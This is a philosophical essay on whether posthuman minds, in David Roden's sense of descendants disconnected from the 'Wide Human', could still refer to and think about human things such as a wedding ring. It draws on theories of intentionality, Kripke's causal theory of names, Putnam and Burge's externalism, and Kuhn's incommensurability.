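# Could Posthuman Minds Still Think About Human Things?

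## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose a wedding ring is lying on a kitchen table. Anyone who walks in can easily think that it is gold, that somebody took it off to do the washing-up, or that the owner will want it back. Philosophers of mind and language have argued for well over a century about what makes a thought like this one about the ring. A smaller and more recent literature deals with posthuman minds, meaning minds that descend from humans or their technology and differ from human minds far more than humans differ from one another. Could such a mind still think about the ring, and could it think of it as a wedding ring?

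The idea of minds so different from human ones owes a good deal to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 he argued that technology that creates greater-than-human intelligence would end human dominance of the planet, and that the resulting minds might be so vast that humans have no models for what they would do. The philosopher David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) doesn't require posthumans to be more intelligent than people. It defines a posthuman as a descendant of humans that has become able, through technical change, to function outside the human world, which Roden calls disconnection. A posthuman might have capacities for which humans have no concepts and lack some that humans take for granted, which could include the capacity to think about rings.

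A ring is a good test case because it is several things at once. It is a band of metal with a mass and a melting point. It is also the particular ring that one person gave to another. And it is a wedding ring, which nothing could be in a world without marriage. A mind might still be able to think about the metal but no longer about the marriage, or the reverse.

### Intentionality, content, reference, concept

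Intentionality is the property of mental states of being about something, or directed at it. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* connects with the image of a bow that the mind can aim at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. Intentionality covers more than intending to do something. An intention to pick up a ring has intentionality, but so do the belief that it is gold, the fear of losing it and the sight of it on the table. People can also think about dinosaurs, which died out long ago, and numbers, which have no location, so distance in space or time does not by itself prevent a thought from being about something.

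The content of a mental state is what it represents, including how it represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* calls "content" a deliberately vague term, close to "meaning". The vagueness does little harm as long as content includes how a thing is represented. The standard example uses Hesperus and Phosphorus, two old names for the planet Venus. Ava sees Hesperus and believes that it is shining, but she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks "Phosphorus" names a different planet. The belief she has and the one she lacks differ in content, though both are about Venus. Similarly, a jeweller may think of a ring as "that eighteen-carat band" while its owner thinks of it as "my ring".

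Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out, as the name "Barack Obama" picks out a certain man. People refer too, as *The essence of reference* (2008) points out, using words and concepts. Philosophers disagree about how much somebody must know about a thing to refer to it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that a name picks out whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker has in mind. Saul Kripke replied with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) retells. Somebody overhears the name "Feynman" and knows at most that Feynman is a physicist, which is true of many people. This person can still ask "Who is Feynman?", and the question is about Feynman. If Kripke is right, people can refer to things they know very little about. Externalists, who hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's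 surroundings, history or community, build on such cases.

Concepts are harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes them as the building blocks of thoughts, then reports a long dispute over what sort of thing they are. What a posthuman would need in order to have the concept *wedding ring* depends on which view is correct.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares them to words on a page because both are physical items that carry content, with a new instance of the concept each time somebody thinks of birds. On this view, a posthuman has a human concept if something in it is an instance of the same type as the human representation. A very different mind may be unable to have the concept if the type depends on how human brains build the representation, but the difference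 in machinery need not matter if the type depends on content alone.

Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, identify concepts with abilities. On this view, having the concept *wedding ring* means being able to tell wedding rings from other rings and to draw the right inferences, such as that the wearer is probably married. This definition includes no internal mechanism, and critics object that it therefore leaves the ability unexplained.

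On a third view, which goes back to Frege, concepts are abstract "senses", or ways in which a thing can be presented to a thinker. Christopher Peacocke defends a version of this view, partly because it lets different individuals have the same concept through different mental representations. This seems to leave room for posthumans to share our concepts even if their minds represent things differently. But having a concept would then mean grasping a sense, and "grasp" is a metaphor. We still need an account of what it takes for any mind, human or otherwise, to do this.

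Concept possession, on any of these views, is the ability to think with a concept. An older tradition equated it with knowing a definition, such as *adult, unmarried male* for *bachelor*. Few definitions have held up, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with suggesting instead that having a concept consists in appreciating its role in thought. The role of *wedding ring* is quite wide, and includes its connections to promises, spouses, widowhood and pawnshops.

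### Three ways of having a ring in mind

"Thinking about the ring" can mean three things. The first is object-directed thought, which is thought about that particular thing, whatever concepts the thinker uses for it. The second is thinking with the human concept, so that the thinker takes the thing to be a wedding ring. The third is thinking about the concept itself, as an anthropologist might when asking why some societies mark marriage with a band of metal. A married anthropologist looking at her own ring may do all three within a minute, but none of them guarantees the others.

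A visitor from a society that has neither marriage nor jewellery might notice a shiny wedding ring on a table, remember where it lay and come back for it the next day. Her thoughts are about the ring, even though she does not have the concept *wedding ring* and is not thinking about anybody's concepts. Thomas Nagel's imagined Martian, who understands rainbows as physical phenomena but not the human concept of a rainbow, is in a similar position.

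Suppose a man in another city is planning his wedding and thinks that a wedding ring ought to be plain. He uses the concept of a wedding ring fluently, but he has never heard of the ring in the kitchen, and he is thinking about rings, not about concepts. Most people who have the concept probably never think about the concept itself.

The remaining combination, thinking about a concept without being able to think with it, is also possible. Suppose a scholar is working through household records in a script that she can only partly read. One word keeps turning up beside the names of certain women, and she writes in her notes that whatever concept it expressed must have had something to do with status. She is thinking about that concept, though she could not apply it to a single object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of intentionality notes that the concept *dog* applies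 to dogs, while higher-level concepts, such as *being a concept*, apply to the concept *dog*. A thinker may have the higher-level concept without having the lower one. Peacocke's remark that there may be concepts which humans will never acquire is an example, since anyone who understands the remark is thinking about concepts that they do not have.

An argument that posthumans would lose one of these relations therefore doesn't show that they would lose the others. Even if a posthuman could never see marriage as a spouse sees it, it might still keep track of a particular wedding ring for a thousand years and write the definitive history of wedding rings.

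### Could, would, and the question in reverse

Whether posthumans could think about the ring is a separate question from whether they would, just as an adult who can recite the alphabet backwards may never do so. Some arguments that seem to be about the ability are actually about whether posthumans would use it.

Roden's *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, for example, describes a "hyperplastic" agent, one that can change any part of itself, however finely, and remain an agent with that power. A human can expect to keep a belief until contrary evidence turns up. A hyperplastic agent cannot count on this, because its next alteration of itself might remove the belief whatever the evidence. If Donald Davidson was right that no strict laws connect physical changes with psychological ones, the agent also could not work out in advance which alterations would remove the belief.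 Roden concludes that the agent would have no use for describing itself in terms of beliefs and desires.

That is a conclusion about usefulness. It could become one about ability, since an agent that can edit itself may well delete what it does not use. But the agent could presumably restore what it deleted, so it would be unable to think about human things only in the sense that a person who has never studied Finnish is unable to speak it. The claim that posthumans could not think about human things is most interesting if it means that they also could not regain the ability, at least while remaining the kind of mind they had become.

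Both questions differ from a third, whether humans could understand posthumans, which is the subject of most writing on alien minds. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers the troubling thought that an exotic entity might have experiences humans cannot conceive. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which is about large language models, recalls Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, where human observers never discover the inner organisation of the intelligence they study. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever ask how anyone could recognise non-human contents as contents. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden denies that there are grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle, and adds that technology able to create them might also support interfaces between them and humans. But his paper on hyperplastic agents concludes that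 those agents would be uninterpretable to anyone who still relied on the concepts of belief and desire.

Even a proof that humans could never understand posthumans would leave open whether posthumans could think about the ring. A parent can know exactly what a four-year-old means by "the monster" even though the four-year-old cannot understand the parent's mortgage.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) criticizes philosophers for either assuming from the start that aliens share the human architecture of beliefs, desires and reasons, or concluding, as Davidson did, that whatever very different aliens do cannot count as a language. Davidson's position rests on interpretationism, the view that having a mental state consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. An interpretationist who also thinks that the interpreter must be human, or much like one, cannot separate the two directions,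 because on that view a mind that humans cannot in principle make sense of has no thoughts about the ring.

### If intentionality is not a relation

The discussion so far has treated thinking about the ring as a relation between a thinker and a ring, but some philosophers deny that it is one. Brentano came to doubt it because one thing can be larger than another only if both exist, whereas a person can think of something that does not exist. Anna Karenina is fictional, for example, but a person can still love her. In 1911 Brentano suggested that mental reference might be only "quasi-relational".

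*Is Intentionality a Relation?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue. One character defends the Naive View, on which thinking about an ordinary object just is standing in a special relation to it. The others raise two objections. First, people think about Santa Claus and hallucinate full bottles of beer, and in these cases there is no such object to be related to. Second, even when the object exists, it is hard to see how being related to something across the room could present it to the mind and affect what the thinker infers and does, when a relation such as being taller than somebody does neither.

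The Abstract Contents View, which Bourget favours, also treats thought as a relation, but to abstract entities such as propositions rather than to things like rings and people. On this view, a thought counts as being about a ring because the ring satisfies the thought's content well enough.

Mendelovici prefers the Aspect View, on which content is a feature of a mental state, somewhat as a limp is a feature of a walk, rather than something the thinker is related to. Having thoughts of the ring kind is therefore separate from referring to the actual ring. The character who speaks for the view says that thinkers refer to things, when they do, because they accept conditions, mostly without noticing, on what in the world would count as matching their thoughts.

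On the Aspect View, the question about posthumans splits in two. The first question is whether a posthuman could have states of the ring kind. According to the dialogue, two people never literally share a content. They have contents of the same or a similar type because they are similarly constituted and have similar enough histories, and a posthuman may have neither the constitution nor the history. The second question is whether a posthuman would accept conditions that the ring in the kitchen satisfies. It might do so even if its contents resembled nothing in a human head. It might also have thoughts much like the owner's without referring to anything with them.

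The dialogue contains a serious objection to this picture, which is that thinkers seem to need to be able to refer to something already before they can lay down what their thoughts refer to. The reply is that thinkers can refer directly to their own mental states and work outwards from there. Humans face this difficulty as much as posthumans do, whether or not the reply succeeds. The word "reference" remains usable on all three views, which differ over how reference comes about.

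### Five cases

"Posthuman" covers candidates that have little in common, so an argument that works for one may fail for another. The five below differ in how much contact they or their ancestors have had with human things, what form their thinking takes, and how much of themselves they keep over time.

- A gradually enhanced person. She starts out as the owner of the ring, and over many decades technology extends her memory, attention and reasoning. She fits Nick Bostrom's definition of a posthuman, which asks for at least one central capacity far beyond anything that a present-day human could reach without new technology.
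- An upload living in a virtual world. Someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy spends its life among simulated tables and simulated rings.
- A networked collective that thinks without language. Roden imagines "non-symbolic workspaces", shared media of thought so rich that language falls out of use. Propositional attitudes might then go too, that is, states such as beliefs and desires whose content a "that" clause can give.
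- An agent that rewrites any part of itself. This is Roden's hyperplastic agent, and it may begin with a perfectly good memory of the ring and the power to alter whatever that memory depends on.
- A mind built from scratch. It was never a human being and never wore a ring, though its makers live among people who do. Roden's wide notion of descent still counts it as a descendant of humans, because humans or their technology brought it about.

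## What disconnection from humanity means in Roden's account

When Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that human models would fail, he was mainly worried about forecasting. He compared the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth. He thought science-fiction writers had already run into the problem. When they extrapolated carefully, they found a point in the future that they could not see past, and that point kept getting closer.

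Vinge called a human-like mind that just ran faster "weakly" superhuman. To suggest how much stranger a strongly superhuman mind might be, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would ever produce a human insight. Roden (2010) writes in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* that, if the comparison holds, people could no more expect to understand a strongly superhuman mind than a rat could expect to understand justice, number theory or public transportation.

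This comparison is about how well a lesser mind can understand a greater one. In the other direction, it is fairly encouraging. A dog's owner can easily think about the bone under the sofa, and knows things about it that the dog never will, such as that it came from a cow. But the owner may lack the dog's own way of thinking of the bone, if dogs have one. By analogy, a posthuman could easily think about the ring on the kitchen table, but it might not be able to think of it as a wedding ring.

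Vinge doesn't seem to have expected much forgetting. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, or it would end up like a repeating loop of tape, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the grown mind could have with its original self. But he thought the later mind would be everything the original was and vastly more.

### Wide descent and the Wide Human

Roden adopts the weaker claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He calls this claim speculative posthumanism, and it leaves open whether the descendants would be better than us. Transhumanism, by contrast, is an ethical view. In an account of Roden's work, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarises it as the view that people can and should use technology to overcome limits on their lifespan, intelligence and well-being.

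Biological descent is too narrow for Roden's purpose, because posthumans might come from a computer laboratory. He therefore defines "wide" descent recursively. Anything that a part of the Wide Human brings about by a technically mediated process is a wide human descendant, and so is anything that a wide human descendant brings about in the same way. If a laboratory builds a machine that designs a second machine, and the second designs a third, all three are wide human descendants, even if the third barely resembles anything the laboratory had in mind.

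The Wide Human is the system of biological humans and the technologies, languages and institutions that depend on them and that they depend on. Financial markets would stop without people, for example, and people would struggle to do long division without numerals that earlier people invented. For Roden, a thing belongs to the Wide Human for as long as it relies on the system to keep functioning and contributes something in return. People, domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes all belong. A wedding ring presumably does too, since it works as a wedding ring only while people keep up the institution of marriage.

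Under the disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant is posthuman if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human through technical alteration, or if it is a wide descendant of something that did. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) restricts the thesis to agents, because otherwise every phone would become posthuman when its owner stopped using it.

Taken literally, Roden's original wording counts some minds as posthuman even if they live among humans. Suppose a machine that left the Wide Human long ago builds a new mind, which moves to a small town, relies on the local power station and gets married. The new mind is posthuman by descent, though it may know a lot about human things such as wedding rings. Roden's 2018 wording appears to exclude it, because under that wording a posthuman must act outside the Wide Human.

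### Independence instead of a lost essence

A more familiar approach would be to define posthumans as lacking something that every human must have. If humans are essentially rational, for example, a descendant that stopped being rational would be posthuman. Roden grants that this would be convenient, because we could list the parts of the human essence, imagine deleting them one at a time, and ask how bad each loss would be.

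Roden objects that the best scientific explanations of how living things and societies came about don't use essences. Natural selection operates on differences between individuals, and many philosophers of biology regard a species as a population held together by its members' relations to one another. Roden uses Ernst Mayr's account as a model, in which sexually reproducing species stay distinct because they don't interbreed. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar has proposed that posthumans would appear when enhancement created a similar barrier between enhanced and ordinary people. Roden likes the form of this proposal but not its reliance on interbreeding, because genetic engineering already moves genes between species and machines don't breed at all.

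Roden distinguishes posthumans from humans by their independence rather than by a failure to interbreed. He treats the Wide Human as one large, scattered individual, and posthumans as former parts of it that can manage on their own. *Posthuman Life*, a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds this a convincing reply to critics who say that posthumans are possible only if humans have an essence. These critics assume that significant differences between biological categories must be differences of essence, and Roden has shown how to do without that assumption.

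Because Roden's test for disconnection is independence, whether posthumans keep human concepts is a substantive question. If his definition had instead made a grasp of human concepts part of the human essence, it could have been true by definition that some posthumans lack them, and we would have learned nothing about minds.

Other critics reject the idea of a break between humans and posthumans. The literary theorist Katherine Hayles argues that technology has shaped the human species throughout its history. The philosopher Andy Clark regards humans as "natural born cyborgs" whose thinking already includes the paper they do sums on, and concludes that anyone who understands this will stop believing in a posthuman future. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, calls it "rather facile" to treat the posthuman purely as a figure set to supplant the human.

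Roden accepts most of the history of humans and their tools changing together. He cites the argument that dairy farming altered the bodies of its inventors' descendants by favouring genes that let adults digest milk. But the fact that humans and tools have changed together so far doesn't rule out that some part of that system could one day leave it, and Roden claims only that this is possible. Herbrechter's complaint applies better to popular accounts that treat the replacement of humans as an inevitable stage of evolution.

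### Routes out of the Wide Human

Roden describes several ways a disconnection might begin, and stresses that none is a prediction. One starts from Vinge's suggestion that superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth, so that pieces of ego could be copied and merged. Such minds might have experiences without experiencing themselves as lasting subjects. In support, Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that human subjectivity depends on having sense organs and limbs physically integrated in a single body. A swarm of mobile processors has no such body, so its experience might be radically impersonal.

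Immanuel Kant gives some reason to doubt that a mind without a self could think about a ring. As Roden explains, Kant holds that the subject unifies sensory information into experience of a common, objective world. Without that unification, there might be a yellow glint and a hard edge, but no experience of a ring. Kant did allow for a mind with "intellectual intuition", which would produce its objects instead of organising impressions of them, and Roden uses this to argue that non-subjective intelligence is at least a coherent idea. But this is little help with the ring, because a mind that produced its own objects would hardly be thinking about one that a jeweller had already made.

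A swarm is a better candidate. Suppose it has a hundred units in the kitchen and pools their readings well enough to follow the ring as it rolls off the table. It needs to treat the hundred readings as readings of one thing, but it may not need a sense of itself as an observer. It would have more trouble thinking "that ring is mine".

Roden also imagines "non-symbolic workspaces" replacing language. If Donald Davidson was right that propositional attitudes require language, minds that lost it would lose their beliefs and desires too. Davidson argued that to believe anything, one must understand that one could be mistaken. This involves seeing that other people may have true or false beliefs about the same topic, which he thought required a shared language.

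Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, challenges the link to language, partly with empirical evidence. But even if Davidson was right, Roden's scenario replaces one format for thought with another, and a rich form of thinking continues. Showing that the ring could not appear in the new format would take a further argument.

Roden also argues that a change of format would lead to disconnection because propositional attitudes act as a filter. Human society depends on promises, reports and requests. Beings who could not formulate these might be unable to take part in it, much as animals with incompatible sexual organs cannot interbreed, and so would gradually "bud off".

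However, being unable to take part in human conversation does not show that something can do without humans. Toothbrushes cannot converse, but they remain in the Wide Human because they depend on it. A community of wordless thinkers whose workspaces ran on hardware that humans repaired would be in much the same position, and would have to learn to do the repairs themselves in order to disconnect.

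The disconnection need not be complete. Some non-propositional thinkers might keep a vestigial ability to converse with humans, and Roden suggests that others might be "bi-formatted", able to think in both ways and so act as interfaces between the two populations. Such a thinker could tell the ring's owner, in an ordinary sentence, that the ring is behind the toaster. If the thinker had found this out through the wordless format, that format could still represent the ring. If the thinker had to switch back to sentences to think about rings, it might not be able to. Bi-formatted thinkers would therefore provide unusually good evidence about what the wordless format can represent, though they could tell humans only what can be put into words.

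### Could humans interpret them?

Roden has changed his mind about whether humans could understand posthumans, and has also changed what he means by "disconnection". In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract for the later essay, he uses "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives would be cognitively inaccessible to humans or beyond the reach of human values. In the essay itself, he uses the term for the claim about independence and argues that no posthuman would be uninterpretable in principle.

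In this argument, a "radical alien" is a being that humans could never understand, whatever happened. Such a being could exist only if the inability to understand it were a necessary part of human cognition, that is, part of a human cognitive essence. If there are no such essences, there is no fixed class of things that humans cannot understand, and so no grounds for putting posthumans in it.

This proves less than it seems to, because even without an essence, people with ordinary brains may happen to have limits on what they can understand. Roden accepts that posthuman thinking might be incomprehensible to anyone whom technology had not altered to an equivalent degree. According to the abstract, too, posthumans might be interpretable without being interpretable by us. "Interpretable in principle" may mean only that someone could understand posthumans by becoming rather like them.

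By 2016 Roden was more willing to believe in radical aliens. Synthetic Zero's *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016) reproduces a passage from his "Dark Posthumanism" in which he says that posthumans could be "effectively uninterpretable" and that there is reason to think some possible posthumans would be radical aliens. He doesn't infer this from disconnection. In the same passage he takes up the philosopher Ray Brassier's point about realism, that a thing can be independent of minds and still be intelligible, and adds that the same is true of agents independent of humans.

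One reason Roden gives in the 2018 paper for thinking posthumans might be uninterpretable is that a hyperplastic agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. This avoids the argument against radical aliens, because the obstacle lies in how the agent is built and does not depend on a human essence. But Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and concedes that significant degrees of it may be impossible in worlds like ours, so it is weak evidence that any actual posthuman would be uninterpretable.

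His other reason is what he calls dark phenomena, features of experience that people don't come to understand just by having them. Time seems to flow continuously, for example, but nobody can attend to it finely enough to check. If people understand their own experience so poorly, they are in a bad position to say what any possible mind's experience must be like.

In a dialogue between Scylla and Charybdis, Roden considers the objection that an agent nobody could recognise as an agent is not an agent. He answers that defining agents by what humans are disposed to call agents is no use when the topic is a future that may have no humans in it. But he admits that without a settled notion of agency, the disconnection thesis no longer provides criteria for when a disconnection has happened. If a mining robot in the asteroid belt stopped replying, its owners might be unable to tell whether it had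 become posthuman or broken down.

Konior and Roden (2020) discuss a still more sceptical position in *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*. They quote Roden's remark that we have "no transcendental access" to the space of posthuman possibilities before making it. Roughly, nobody can map that space by working out in advance what all minds must be like. If so, nobody can prove beforehand either that every posthuman would lose the ring or that every one would keep it. This doubt applies less to arguments about a particular kind of mind, such as an upload with human memories, because they start from a description of that mind.

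### What independence leaves open

Disconnection depends on what an agent needs to keep going. A thousand uploads aboard a ship that repairs itself and needs nothing from Earth would be posthuman by Roden's definition. One of them could still remember the ring she left on the kitchen table and be annoyed about leaving it. Unless uploading itself prevents such thoughts, she would be a posthuman thinking about human things.

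At the other extreme, a posthuman in Roden's sense may not think about anything. In his 2014 book he requires only that agents maintain themselves and exploit the world to survive, and it seems a very sophisticated mould could do that without thinking. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that such agents need not be moral agents.

Roden says that leaving the Wide Human implies nothing about a descendant's intrinsic properties, meaning the ones it has whatever its surroundings are like. This does not quite settle the matter, because externalists deny that being about a ring is an intrinsic property of a thought. If they are right, a posthuman might leave with everything inside it unchanged and still lose some of its thoughts. An argument that disconnection would have this effect needs an extra premise, which is that the content of thought depends on membership in human practices.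 Written out, it would go something like this:

1. Posthumans function outside the Wide Human.
2. Anything that functions outside the Wide Human takes no part in human practices.
3. A mind can think about human things only while it takes part in human practices.
4. So posthumans cannot think about human things.

It is doubtful that functioning outside the Wide Human means taking no part in human practices. Someone who inherits a fortune may keep working even though she no longer needs the salary. Similarly, a posthuman that could survive without humans might still attend their weddings, or even conduct them. The thousand uploads raise a different difficulty because they could marry one another and exchange rings. Their practice would continue the human one without any biological humans, and defenders of the argument have to say whether it counts as a human practice.

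The extra premise is that thinking about human things requires taking part in human practices. This is much more plausible for some thoughts than for others. Perhaps nobody could have the concept *wedding ring* without a place in some practice of marrying. But a wild crow that carries off a wedding ring seems to be thinking about that particular ring, even though crows have no such practice. Anyone who applies the premise to all thought would have to deny that the crow is thinking about the ring.

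Roden describes a widely shared view that serious agency consists in taking part in linguistic or cultural practices. He notes that this view rules out almost any agency in non-human animals. He objects that behaviour counts as a practice only if a competent interpreter would judge it to be one, so the view relies on an interpreter whose competence it leaves unexplained. Even if this objection succeeds against the view of agency, a defender of the premise about content might have another account of what makes something a practice.

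The premise also requires a mind to take part now. Suppose instead that a mind could think about wedding rings because it, or those it got the concept from, once dealt with them. Disconnection would then not take the concept away, since a posthuman that leaves the Wide Human keeps its history.

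## Reference through causal history and deference

If externalists are right, a posthuman's history may be all it needs to refer to human things. Externalism answers a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with another example about Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief seems to be a state inside her, but it would be a different belief if it were about somebody else. How can a state inside Ava essentially involve a man she has never seen? An externalist can reply that it does so through things outside her, such as the news reports she has heard and the people who wrote them. Externalism offers the most promising argument that posthumans could still refer to our things, and it has wide support, though Noam Chomsky is among those who reject it. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sawyer as saying, "We're all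 externalists now."

### How a name travels

The overheard name "Feynman" is one of several cases that Saul Kripke brings against the description theory of names in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. Another is about the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he took the proof from the manuscript of an unknown man named Schmidt. The description theory implies that these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt is the one who fits the description. Kripke thinks they plainly refer to Gödel and have a false belief about him.

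Kripke also gives real cases. He had heard that Richard Dedekind was the first to discover the axioms for the natural numbers that bear Giuseppe Peano's name. If so, someone who credits Peano with discovering them has a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Dedekind. Jonah is a more extreme case. Kripke says biblical scholars think Jonah was a real prophet but that almost nothing in the story about him happened, so nearly everything an ordinary reader believes about him may be true of nobody.

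Kripke's alternative starts with something like a baptism. Parents name a baby and mention the baby to their friends, and the name spreads from one person to the next. Someone far down the chain can refer to that person without remembering who passed the name on. The actual chain determines whom the name refers to, whatever the speaker believes about it. A man who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator refers to the orator, even if he mistakenly thinks he got the name from someone who used it for a German spy. By the same rule, a posthuman with a muddled record of where its names came from could still use them to refer to what they originally named.

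Kripke says that terms for natural kinds, such as "gold", work in much the same way. We can imagine somebody pointing at some samples and using "gold" to name the substance that almost all of them are made of, since a few might be fool's gold. People who have never seen gold can then pick up the word from others. When chemists discover that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they learn something about the stuff everyone was already talking about. They could even learn that it isn't really yellow.

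Kripke offers this as a better picture of reference, not a complete theory, and he admits that a causal chain isn't always enough. A chain may well connect children's use of "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but the children are probably not talking about the saint. Kamp (2022) gives a more detailed account in *The Links of Causal Chains*, where a speaker gains command of a name by getting it from someone who already has it, and each such transfer in principle preserves the reference. He locates the chains in networks of mental representations labelled with the same name, in the minds of past and present users. A posthuman could presumably join such a network by forming a labelled representation of its own.

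### Twin Earth and arthritis

Hilary Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a substance with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that even if a man on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have exactly the same thoughts and feelings, the first refers to H₂O when he says "water" and the second refers to XYZ. Each uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as the local samples, and chemists may take a long time to find out what that is.

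Twin Earth shows only that two minds can match on the inside and still refer to different things. Posthumans raise nearly the reverse question, which is whether minds that differ greatly on the inside can refer to the same thing. Kripke's cases are more useful here because they involve people with very different beliefs, although all of them are human.

Putnam also pointed out that speakers divide up the work of knowing what their words apply to. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. In another of his examples, most people who wear a gold wedding ring care whether it is really gold, but few of them could test it, so they rely on people who can. Putnam compared many words to a steamship, which needs a crew, and said philosophers had thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use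 alone.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the point from the reference of words to the content of thoughts. His argument has three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.
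2. Now imagine that the man has exactly the same physical history and the same inner experiences, up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his thigh. The only difference is that his community uses the word "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this second situation nobody has given the man the notion of arthritis, because the word he has learned means something else. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis.

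The man is internally the same in both situations, so the difference in what he believes must come from his community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls the general thesis anti-individualism, the view that the natures of most mental states that represent things depend on more than the individual's own body and other characteristics.

The man treats the doctor as correcting him about a disease they both have in mind. This is deference, which means using a word or concept with the meaning that others give it, without fully knowing that meaning. A critic could object that the man never had the ordinary concept of arthritis. Perhaps he had a private concept that also covered the ailment in his thigh, and his belief was true of whatever that concept picked out. But then he ought to have told the doctor that they were talking about different things, and he didn't.

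Deference matters for the term "wedding ring" because wedding rings, unlike samples of gold, share no underlying chemistry. Some are platinum and some are silicone. Suppose a posthuman has picked up the term and thinks that all wedding rings are gold. If Burge is right, it has a false belief about wedding rings, just as the patient in his example has a false belief about arthritis.

### The argument for posthumans

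The case that posthumans would keep reference to our objects can now be put in premises:

1. A name or kind term can keep its reference through very large changes in the beliefs of the people who use it.
2. A posthuman may inherit names and kind terms from humans or from human records.
3. A mind that inherits a term with its reference intact can use the term to refer to what humans refer to.
4. So a posthuman may be able to refer to what humans refer to.

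This conclusion applies only to posthumans that inherit something from humans. They could refer to human things without fully grasping the concepts, just as someone who has only overheard Feynman's name can refer to him without being able to say much about him.

The second premise looks easy to satisfy while humans are around to talk to, but less obviously so if only an archive remains. Human scholars have been in a similar position. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for well over a thousand years, but Egyptologists now refer to the pharaoh Hatshepsut by a name they recovered from inscriptions. It doesn't seem to matter that the causal chain ran through those inscriptions for most of that time.

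It also seems possible to defer to people who have died. A historian who wonders whether a garment counted as a toga is asking how Romans used the word, though no Roman is alive to correct her. Putnam suggested that speakers in 1750 could be seen as sharing the work of using "water" with later chemists. If speakers can share this work with people not yet born, a posthuman might share it with humans who have died.

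### Newton's mass and Priestley's air

The history of science tests the first premise, because people have kept a word while changing nearly everything they believed about the thing it names. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that in such cases the meaning changes too, making the old and new theories "incommensurable". *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) collects the main passages. Kuhn rejected physicists' usual claim that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at speeds far below that of light. He said that the resulting equations look like Newton's, but "mass" in them still has Einstein's meaning. Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy, so Kuhn concluded that the word has different physical referents in the two theories.

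Feyerabend argued more generally that the principles of an old theory help determine what its terms mean. A better theory usually contradicts some of those principles, so scientists drop them, and the terms lose their old meanings. If he is right, a posthuman science that replaced ours might have no word for anything we talked about, even if it kept all our words.

This argument assumes that a term's reference depends on the theory around it, which Kripke uses his examples to attack. The assumption is a strong one. Kuhn said, for example, that part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth" was something in a fixed position. But they lived on the same planet as Copernicus and could point at it, so it is more natural to say that they were wrong about its motion than that they were referring to something else or to nothing. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that kind terms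 can change their reference but argues that Kuhn's side has not conclusively established that changes of theory cause this.

Norton traces the dispute to an unstated assumption about how closely packed the possible referents are. Suppose a bag holds coins of about 5 grams each and its contents weigh 51 grams. We conclude that there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. When possible referents are spaced out like this, a description can contain quite large errors and still pick out the right thing, but when they are packed closely together, as mathematical functions are, the slightest error makes it pick out something else. Norton argues that Kuhn's examples fail if the possible referents are spaced out. Objects like a ring on a kitchen table usually are, at least as humans count objects, so a posthuman could be wrong about many things and still be thinking about the ring rather than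 the teapot.

"Mass" may be a harder case, because relativity contains two quantities the word could refer to. A body's rest mass, also called its proper mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer, and equals the rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 kilograms.

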